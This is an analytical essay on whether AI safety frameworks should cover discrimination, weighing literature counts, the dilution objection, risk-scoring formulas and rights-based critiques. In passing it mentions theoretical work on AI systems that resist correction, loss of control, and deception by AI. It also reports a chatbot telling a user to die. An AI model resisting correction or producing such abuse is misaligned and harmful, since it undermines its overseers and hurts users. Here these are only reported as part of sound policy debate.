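Another argument for a broad view draws on published research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed research published before November 2023 to see which risks it addressed. They searched two large academic databases and found 2,666 papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found another 117 by tracing works related to 11 influential ones (snowball sampling). After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by risk and method.

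The papers fell into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can mislead a system. Others dealt with poor monitoring, badly specified goals, deliberate attacks on models, and machines that do dangerous things while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included theoretical papers on systems that resist correction or threaten human existence. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a later article for a general audience, Kasirzadeh (2025) described the papers explicitly about extinction as "a very small fraction" of the total. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

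Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues an older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They think presenting it mainly as a defence against extinction drives away researchers with other motives and misleads the public. This framing may also turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

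Their findings count against the idea that AI safety research has always been about catastrophes, but they provide much less evidence about fairness. Discrimination is not one of the eight kinds of risk, and biased systems come up only in passing. The choice of search terms explains part of this pattern. "Robust" matches a lot of engineering research on reliability, while a paper that uses only the terms "fairness" or "bias" would not match. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they largely left out preprints and online forums, where many people who worry about existential risk publish. A search that included those would probably have found more papers about extinction.

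*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI research, also shows how much such counts depend on definitions. It classes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination as AI ethics. It defines AI safety as covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so research on social bias in language models usually counts as ethics. The researchers point out that their finding about which field research on race falls into therefore follows partly from their definitions, and they do not base their argument on it.

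Accounts of the history also differ. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, said in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition and that Britain's institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophes used the term "AI safety", while people who studied bias saw themselves as working in separate fields. Most of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected are about neither bias nor extinction, so they don't quite fit either account.

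Treating AI safety as a branch of engineering may even make it harder to include fairness, because safety engineering has traditionally focused on harm to health, property and the environment, as Fearnley and Habli describe. Some unequal treatment is a safety failure by that standard because it can kill people, though a lost job interview is not. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. During the COVID pandemic these devices routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in patients with darker skin. Cars designed around an average male body have similarly put women at greater risk of death. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the engineering definition because it would also exclude philosophical work on power-seeking machines and proposals for government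 licensing.

Kasirzadeh offers a political reason for the engineering approach. Societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, she writes, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. This argument fits discrimination poorly, because most people oppose discrimination in general but disagree about which gaps between groups are unfair and what to do about them.

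### Testing the system around the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to describing what a shared framework would contain. It takes a sociotechnical approach, which means studying people and institutions together with the technology, and proposes testing every risk at three levels. Capability tests examine what a model and its parts can do, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic impact tests examine the effects on society, the economy and the environment once many people use it.

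The same levels work for very different dangers. Weidinger and colleagues suggest checking whether a model can produce hazardous biological information, then how easily people could act on it, and how a resulting hazard might spread. For the résumé screener, a developer could compare scores for résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers could then watch whether recruiters correct the screener's ranking or follow it. Finally, a government could look at employment across the labour market, where a gap too small for any one employer to notice may become visible.

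Weidinger and colleagues list representation and toxicity harms beside misinformation, dangerous information and malicious use. They argue that separate communities studied ethical and safety risks, partly because one kind of harm seemed nearer in time than the other, and that generative AI is bringing the two together. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the study of accidents in software-based systems. Researchers in that field treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system.

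When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the tests available in October 2023, they found 83 for representational harm. Sixty of these covered only text, and several benchmarks treated gender as binary or looked only at skin colour. Tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare for every kind of risk. Researchers have since written many more tests, but the survey shows that a framework could list bias as a risk while its users checked only a few familiar stereotypes.

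Unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Weidinger and colleagues discuss stopping a release. They want test results to have consequences, and they say that organisations deploying AI must be able to delay a system, cancel it or suspend it after launch. They do not propose a numerical limit for bias. They think acceptable performance depends on the use, and that legitimate limits have to come from expert groups, democratic institutions or other fair procedures that involve the people affected.

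The Google DeepMind researchers also divide the evaluation work, giving developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities. They consider the companies that build applications best placed to test how people interact with the system, and governments and other outside bodies often best placed to study systemic effects. Much of the evidence about the résumé screener would therefore come from people other than the developer, and some of it only after release. A national framework that can give duties to several parties suits this division better than one company's release policy does. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* did not cover discrimination, two years after the company's researchers made the proposal.

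### Safety and social justice

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) brought the sociotechnical argument to a wider audience in *Science*. They judged the dominant technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. At the time, Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and preparing for the Bletchley summit. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

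Some researchers have tried this kind of collaboration. Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports that Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public helped to write the principles for training a model. The model did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles that researchers had written. One participant warned that nobody yet knew how to interpret the results of such training. Others might worry that it comes too late to remove biases a model has already learned. Still, the experiment used a standard safety technique to reduce bias, which is the sort of exchange that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend.

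Lazar and Nelson give safety a wider meaning than Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they warn that, without checks, people use advanced technology to gain money and influence while human rights, social justice and democracy suffer. They add that making AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. On this view, an AI safety framework could cover an applicant who is owed an explanation as well as one who loses a job to a biased score. Vallor and Luger are more cautious about calling everything safety. They ask whether people would be willing to trade justice for safety, which makes sense as a question only if the two can conflict.

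## The case for leaving fairness out: the dilution objection

People who want to keep fairness out of a risk framework usually argue that including it weakens the work on the gravest risks. Few argue that discrimination is harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti in 2024 that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from the project of making banks' loan decisions fair. He said that the two risks are different and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

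This complaint is the dilution objection. It combines at least five arguments:

1. Money, staff and political attention are limited. Whatever people spend on fairness they cannot spend on preventing catastrophes, so a broader framework does less about catastrophes.
2. A framework has to tell people what to do first. If "safety" covers every value that AI might affect, it ranks nothing and guides no decision.
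3. Safety engineers control risks that they can identify, estimate and trace to a cause. They cannot do this for harms spread through a whole society, so a framework that includes such harms creates duties nobody can carry out.
4. Different properties need different tests. If developers report fairness and catastrophic risk under one heading, an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.
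5. Fairness divides political parties more than pandemics do. A framework that takes a position on fairness will lose supporters, and its protections against catastrophe may go with them.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest. For example, an official might fear the political consequences of including fairness but believe that engineers could handle it well.

### How the meaning of "safety" widened

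Fearnley and Habli explain the growth of "AI safety" with "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of words for harm. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for children's aggression that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later came to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unintentional act (which Haslam calls vertical creep), and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online (horizontal creep).

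Fearnley and Habli think the word "safety" has widened both vertically and horizontally. They start from the engineer's traditional list of harms to health, property and the environment. Vertical creep added milder harms to health, such as low mood after long conversations with a chatbot. Horizontal creep added systemic injustice, including biased hiring and lending, and also existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, originally counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, before Kyle removed bias from its remit.

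This history is awkward for anyone who wants to include extinction but not discrimination. Extinction caused by an engineered pandemic fits the engineers' traditional list of harms, because it is harm to human health on the largest possible scale. But Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk, as its advocates use the term, also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. A future in which people live comfortably but no longer control what happens to them is about as far from the traditional list as discrimination in hiring.

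Supporters of including fairness cannot appeal to tradition either. They can argue that anyone who accepts one extension has no principled reason to reject the other, but an engineer could reject both.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether widening the meaning of "safe" is progress. They see a benefit for risk management, because people who consider many harms together are more likely to notice how one leads to another. They also expect better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. When "safe" could mean several things, the writer has to specify which harms the safety case covers and who might suffer them. The main drawbacks they describe are quarrels between research communities and a word so broad that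 it becomes "operationally meaningless".

A broad word may also make serious cases sound trivial. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,819 Americans, who learned about severe, marginal or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. The researchers predicted that people who saw marginal examples would regard the harm as less serious, and they concluded that broadening a concept does have this effect. This is a reason to be careful about calling a mildly rude chatbot a safety failure. It is less relevant to discrimination, because a biased hiring system is a different kind of harm from a pandemic, not a milder example of the same kind. The studies also did not cover AI.

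According to David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's institute, people worried about extinction helped broaden AI safety themselves. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that they adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly succeeded, but it also attracted researchers with other interests. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Advocates had popularised that narrower phrase to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier. Others adopted "AI alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with human interests.

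Krueger's account is one participant's recollection, and it conflicts with Nelson's view that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition. If Krueger is right, though, a broad definition once helped the cause it is now said to threaten. The dilution objection covers the drawbacks of a broad term but omits the recruits and respectability it can bring.

### Lists without priorities

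The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is the standard example of a text meant to cover everything. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the signatories had stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun".

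Tasioulas was not arguing for a narrow framework, although writers who defend one sometimes quote this remark. He went on to say he hoped the broad text was an admission that the emphasis on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". On the same page, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both can be right because Tasioulas was describing the declaration and Mittelstadt the summit's focus.

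The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration international agreement on AI safety is a good start* makes the complaint in more detail. The declaration says that governments need to address human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. The article calls this list highly unstructured, since privacy is arguably a human right, ethics surely includes fairness, and human oversight is more of a process than a value. Safety is just one item on the list, although the declaration came from a safety summit. The list would not help a minister who could fund only one new programme decide which to choose.

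Albergotti makes a similar point about institutions. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and reduce carbon emissions. He writes that some people are proposing something like this for AI safety.

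The comparison is persuasive partly because it adds four jobs at once, and an agency that could not manage all four might still manage one. It also concerns a single agency, whereas a framework can divide its duties among several. The United States has a separate commission that enforces the law against employment discrimination, so the workplace safety agency can leave out that subject without leaving workers unprotected. Whether AI frameworks can do the same depends on how well other laws and regulators cover discrimination by AI.

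A long list of risks can still be useful, because people can rank its contents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see how others answered and may then revise their own. It drew on 272 experts and included discrimination among the risks. One participant wrote that unintentional bias in areas such as recruitment, insurance and lending was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year, and that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion even with practical safeguards. These are one person's rough guesses, but a funder could compare them with equally rough guesses about other risks, which isn't possible with the Bletchley list.

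Established regulators also work with more than one kind of requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets both noise and airworthiness standards for aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a medicine is both safe and effective. These requirements are separate, so a manufacturer cannot make up for a weak wing with a quiet engine.

### Putting a pandemic and a hiring gap on one scale

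A few AI developers have tried to combine breadth with priorities. *Whose Safety?* identifies two exceptions to the usual pattern of frontier safety frameworks: Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and the chipmaker NVIDIA covers large-scale discrimination. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which sets out NVIDIA's approach, lists "at-scale discrimination" beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation as hazards that frontier models may present.

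NVIDIA sorts its models into five categories by intended use, capabilities and autonomy. For models in the lowest two, engineers only have to document their test results. A frontier model automatically goes into the highest, where it needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. NVIDIA can therefore include discrimination as a risk without giving every model the same scrutiny. However, it was not developing frontier models when it published the framework, so including discrimination had not yet created much extra work.

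In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64, using this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four terms can be 0.5, 1 or 2. Suppose the résumé screener's gap has a high probability (4), permanently deprives some applicants of a job (2), builds up gradually (0.5), is hard to detect (1) and affects applicants uniformly (1). It scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. The hazard of a model helping someone start a pandemic, if it has a very low probability but the maximum on every other term, scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16.

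On this scale the hiring gap outranks the pandemic. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard affects or how badly it harms each of them, so a thousand deaths and a billion deaths can score the same. The omission also distorts the screener's score, which is 20 whether the screener processes 100 applications or five million. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact scores matter less than the comparison between different kinds of risk, but leaving out scale and severity makes that comparison wrong.

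The example gives the dilution objection its most concrete support, because a broad framework with a poor scoring rule could lead people to work on the wrong problem. But the fault lies in the scoring rule, and adding a term for the size of the harm would help. A framework could also avoid comparing harms by setting a separate response to each. Developers would have to stop a release if they found evidence of weapons capability, and to measure, publish and try to close any gap in pass rates. They could then act on either harm without first deciding how many unfair rejections equal one death.

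### Harms spread through a society

Fearnley, Habli and eight co-authors make the most careful argument that safety methods do not suit discrimination. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending AI safety beyond physical harm to psychological harm, but not to systemic harm. It counts biased court decisions, unequal access to healthcare and the erosion of democratic norms as systemic harms.

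Fearnley and colleagues describe several practical obstacles to assessing systemic harms, which are often indirect and slow to appear. Political decisions, culture and the structure of the economy all influence these harms, so an engineer can't easily say how much the AI system contributed. Estimates rest on speculative assumptions about how widely and how soon people will use AI. Some of the harms are also, in a sense, "non-testable", because examining a model's output can't reveal an effect that only emerges across a society over many years. They call the resulting difficulties for safety assessment intractable.

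They argue that toxic output is different, and show how an engineer could analyse it with a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event, a chatbot producing abuse, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as developers failing to monitor the system, go on the left, along with measures that might prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. Its consequences, from minor distress to serious psychological harm, go on the right, along with measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a user can interact with the chatbot. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about grandparents by telling the user to die.

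Leaving fairness out would split the usual entry for "bias and toxicity", because a framework would still cover insults but drop most discrimination. The split is practical because insults are much easier to detect than a gap in how a screening tool treats different groups.

However, it is doubtful that all discrimination belongs in the same category as the erosion of democracy. An engineer could draw a bow-tie diagram for the screener too. The event in the middle is the model giving one group of applicants lower scores than similarly qualified applicants from other groups. Skewed hiring records are a cause, and testing the model on matched résumés before release is a preventive measure. Extra rejections are the consequence, and regular audits and a right of appeal limit them. The diagram stops being useful for long-term consequences, where someone would have to estimate how 100,000 rejections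 a year affect a group's wealth over a generation, but a developer can correct the gap in scores without that estimate.

Safety engineers already do something similar with pollution. Fearnley and colleagues note that the field traditionally dealt with harm to people and property, then added environmental damage, and that working with outside specialists helped. Pollution also builds up slowly, and its effects depend on politics and economics. The engineer designing a power station doesn't have to forecast its effect on the climate, because a regulator can limit its emissions. A limit on the gap in pass rates would work the same way. It would be harder to enforce, since employers hold much of the data, and people would first have to agree on which gap to measure.

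The same obstacles apply to some risks that narrow frameworks include. Estimates of the chance of losing control of advanced AI also rest on speculative assumptions, and the outcome would depend on politics, competition and how widely people relied on AI. If these obstacles are grounds for excluding hiring discrimination, they also count against including loss of control.

A framework can instead use different methods for different risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible, and a systematic review of scenarios or sources of risk where the margin of error would be unacceptably large. It also recommends that developers assign AI systems to risk tiers at set points throughout the systems' life cycle. Scenarios are less precise than measurements, but they let a framework include a harm without inventing a number for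 it.

### Limited attention

Finite budgets don't by themselves mean that work on fairness takes money from work on catastrophes, but research on government agencies gives some reason to expect a conflict. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) studied US agencies with several goals. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quoted his prediction that agencies do systematically worse on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on the hard-to-measure goals earns fewer rewards.

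For AI, this suggests that easy tests will crowd out difficult ones. Developers can count the insults in a model's output but not the catastrophes they avert, and the screener's two-point gap is also hard to measure. A developer with a single entry for "bias and toxicity" might therefore reduce insults while neglecting both the gap and catastrophic risks.

Carrigan (2018) found in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse. Much of the poor performance came from agencies that had to support and restrain the same people. The Minerals Management Service, for instance, regulated offshore drilling while promoting energy development and collecting revenue, and critics blamed this combination after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Testing a model for bias and testing it for weapons knowledge both restrain the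 developer, so they do not conflict in this way. An institute that had to promote the AI industry as well as test its products would be more like the agencies Carrigan describes. Carrigan also warns that the usual remedies, such as ranking the goals or separating the missions, can lead to neglect or poor coordination.

The argument about attention requires evidence that an organisation did less about catastrophes because it took on fairness. Staff hours, budgets and numbers of tests before and after a change of remit would help. Publication counts are weaker evidence, and they do not show one topic simply displacing the other. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

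### Mixed scores

Fearnley and Habli warn that treating safety and other valuable properties as one thing can hide which tests a developer needs and which tradeoffs the developer is making. Suppose a model's score for avoiding toxic output rises from 90 to 98 while its score for refusing to help with weapons falls from 95 to 91. The average rises from 92.5 to 94.5, so a developer who publishes only the average can claim that the model is safer without disclosing that it got worse at refusing to help with weapons.

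This is a good reason not to average the scores, but it doesn't justify leaving either of them out. A developer who publishes both makes the decline easy to see. The argument would be stronger if its supporters could point to companies or regulators that had relied on a merged score. It would also be stronger if they could show that fairness scores mostly rise with general capability, because developers could then easily use them for safetywashing.

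### Political exposure

Fearnley and colleagues mention that the engineers' traditional list has the advantage of being politically neutral, because almost everyone agrees that physical harm is bad. Fairness does not have this advantage. Someone who had attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti they worried that grouping political subjects such as content moderation with bioweapons would make conservatives think of AI safety as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such incidents would damage the whole field.

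Alignment researcher Paul Christiano expressed a similar fear in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their models extremely inoffensive, and Christiano worried that people frustrated by those models would turn against alignment itself. He thought it would be very bad if vaguely confusing alignment with corporate policy undermined efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepted this worry but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on current systems. Casper's position is coherent, because two kinds of research can be closely connected even when presenting them separately is politically convenient.

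Krueger thinks something like the feared backlash has happened. In his account, the Trump administration and technology interests tied AI safety to "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says the attack was easier because early safety work on language models made racial and gender bias a major target. But he is unsure how successful the attack has been, and he thinks bias could concern both parties, since later studies found models biased against conservatives.

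Nelson told Albergotti that a broad definition can attract support from both parties. Her examples were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. They do not include racial or gender bias, the subjects most likely to cause the trouble Albergotti describes, so they show that a broad definition can be popular but not that fairness is.

Tasioulas suggested in the University of Oxford comments that "safety" may have served at Bletchley as a neutral heading that different factions could accept. If so, breadth helped win signatures, although it is easier for governments to sign a declaration than to pass a law. Testing the political argument would require comparing support for the same rules with and without a section on fairness. It would also require knowing whether politicians who object to "woke AI" would vote for a framework confined to catastrophes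 or oppose regulating AI companies in any case.

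## Critics of discrimination who reject the safety framework

Some researchers and campaigners who work to expose discrimination by AI also doubt that fairness belongs in a framework built around catastrophe. Unlike those who raise the dilution objection, they worry that including fairness would weaken the work on fairness rather than the framework. Some argue that governments should deal with documented harms before speculative ones. Others argue that the language of safety turns questions about rights and power into questions about audits and tolerable levels of harm. Few discuss frontier safety frameworks directly, but both arguments suggest that these frameworks are the wrong way to deal with discrimination.

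### Documented harms first

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days later, four of the paper's authors rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that it focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the harms already occurring, such as worker exploitation, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

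Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They wanted the law to hold builders accountable for what their systems produce and require them to disclose their training data and model designs. Their objection applies to some extent to a category like loss of control, which describes a system acting by itself, but less to frontier safety frameworks as a whole, because these place duties on the developer.

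In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute wrote that the real threat from AI was existing dangers such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. They also pointed to routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and urged policymakers to rely on research into actual harms.

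The fact that a harm is already happening is a good reason to act on it, but it is not evidence about how likely a different harm is. If the résumé screener has caused 100,000 extra rejections, that doesn't make an engineered pandemic less likely. Putting documented harms first requires a further premise, which could be that the evidence for the future harm is too weak to act on, or that people know better how to fix the present one. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* relies partly on the second premise, pointing out that researchers have published rigorous studies of present harms and proposed solutions. The essay also gives priority to suffering that is possible with "existing and soon-to-exist technologies", which is a wider category than harm that has already occurred.

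A different argument is based on justice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the fear of "deferred justice", in which marginalised people must wait for equality until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. An applicant rejected by a biased screener has a complaint against a particular employer now, and that complaint is no weaker because a pandemic would be worse.

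### The climate comparison

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* answered the present-harms argument in June 2023 by asking whether people should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. A year later, his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* reported that people had asked him to stop discussing catastrophes because the subject took attention away from human rights. He replied that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing the long-term effects of climate change for the sake of short-term adaptation.

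The comparison shows that present and future harms can both deserve attention, but it is a weaker argument for treating them together. Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Evidence is needed to show that biased hiring and loss of control also share a cause. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, draw a similar comparison and think that AI's present and future harms do share causes, but they acknowledge that these harms sometimes require different work. Climate scientists also have quantitative models of the future. Bengio concedes that AI researchers have nothing equivalent, and he relies on qualitative arguments and surveys of experts, including one from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent.

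In 2023 Bengio wanted a regulatory framework that addressed all the harms of AI and had human rights at its core. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chaired, dropped bias as a topic. These positions are compatible, because a review of evidence can focus on some harms even though a country's regulation as a whole must address them all.

Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from harm happening now. Swoboda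 and colleagues question whether the effects exist, whether talk of extinction causes them, and whether they would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported, although testing whether attention has actually shifted is a separate matter. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two kinds of risk can compete in practice. Someone worried about current systems might spend money on removing bias and toxicity from training data, while someone worried about extinction might regard that work as ineffective. This dispute over spending can arise even if talk of extinction distracts nobody from current harms.

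### After the capabilities arrived

Later events have weakened part of the 2023 argument. In their Scientific American article, Hanna and Bender wrote that language models could not understand text, let alone reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed its Critical rating for Astra's cybersecurity abilities. If Astra can break into someone's computers, it matters little to that person whether it understands anything in Bender's sense. Bengio made the same point in 2024, arguing that the danger depends on what an AI system can achieve, not on whether it has "true" intelligence.

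The charge of hype has also become harder to defend, because a company that only wanted to look powerful would have little reason to hold back its own training, as OpenAI did over Astra.

Some AI systems now have dangerous capabilities, but AI has not caused human extinction or escaped permanently from human control. Those outcomes remain forecasts, while discriminatory hiring already happens. Bender had not changed her priorities by January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* described her as more concerned with immediate risks. But putting existing dangers first now means prioritising some of the risks in frontier safety frameworks too. Automated cyberattacks clearly meet Noema's standard of existing and soon-to-exist technologies. The claim that a rejected applicant should not have to wait for justice does not depend on how capable models are, and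 it has held up better than the claim that the other dangers are imaginary.

### How safety can narrow a political question

The other argument would apply even if every forecast of catastrophe were correct. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought this broader definition was clever politics because it gave rival camps a common cause, but he feared it would limit the remedies people could ask for.

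His evidence comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this aim as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In Murakawa's account, condemning lawless violence helped to legitimise lawful violence. Reformers began to ask whether officials had followed the correct procedures when they searched, arrested or executed someone. Policy shifted from ending violence towards modernising the police, and reforms meant to serve equality helped prisons to grow.

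Chen expects something similar with AI. If a government treats a workplace system as a safety problem, it will ask for audits, reports and technical standards. Workers who object to constant surveillance, or to how employers use their data, will then be able to complain only that an audit was done badly. An employer could close the résumé screener's two-point gap, pass every audit and still collect any personal data it wanted about applicants. Chen does not oppose making AI safer, and he praises people who work to reduce bias and protect privacy. But he advises those who care about real-world harm to resist safety as a broad political banner.

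A single historical analogy cannot show that audits crowd out larger reforms. Audits can also supply the facts reformers need, and Brauner and Chan note that audits exposed bias in facial recognition that people had overlooked. Chen also does not explain what a regulator should require of a company instead of an audit. *Mind the Gap!* records a related complaint from engineers, who find it hard to turn criticism of whole systems into steps a developer can carry out.

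A technical fix can create unfairness that an audit misses. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro cite studies in which toxicity filters and alignment training harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer who measured only the number of toxic outputs could report an improvement even if the filter flagged harmless messages from those speakers as abuse.

Silva and Oduro also ask who gets to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They observe that companies design frontier safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with affected communities. An article on AI alignment in The Conversation similarly argues that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because public debate should settle which risks and values matter. Some people who worry about catastrophe share this concern about power. In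 an interview with Transformer, Yoshua Bengio said that the public and the media pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or to keep politicians in office.

Silva and Oduro argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mention race in their titles or abstracts and none mentions Black communities. These counts don't show that the omission depends on who is harmed, because a severity criterion such as OpenAI's would exclude most gradual, non-lethal harms regardless of who suffered them. But a preoccupation with catastrophe doesn't explain the omission either, because only 28 of the papers are mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by AI or methods of controlling it.

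Silva and Oduro criticise frontier safety frameworks for having no threshold that activates safeguards when a model works worse for some racial groups. A person can therefore distrust the field of AI safety at least as deeply as Chen does and still want its strongest tools to apply to discrimination.

### An acceptable rate of discrimination

Suppose a developer improves the résumé screener until it rejects only one in 10,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group because of race. If the group submits five million applications a year, the screener would still reject 500 people for that reason. A risk manager might call this an acceptable residual risk. Someone who starts from rights would say that each of the 500 has been wronged, and that treating the others fairly does not compensate them.

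*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) defines a rights-based approach as one whose rules apply whatever the level of risk. Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, argued for that approach in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021). They warned against replacing rights with a risk-reduction exercise run by companies with an interest in selling the technology.

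The EU's AI Act is a risk-based law that requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, including the risk of violating fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) attributes the Act's limited attention to rights to its origins in product safety law. The rarity of failures can make it reasonable to sell a ladder that very occasionally breaks, but it is no defense for an employer who rejects an applicant because of race.

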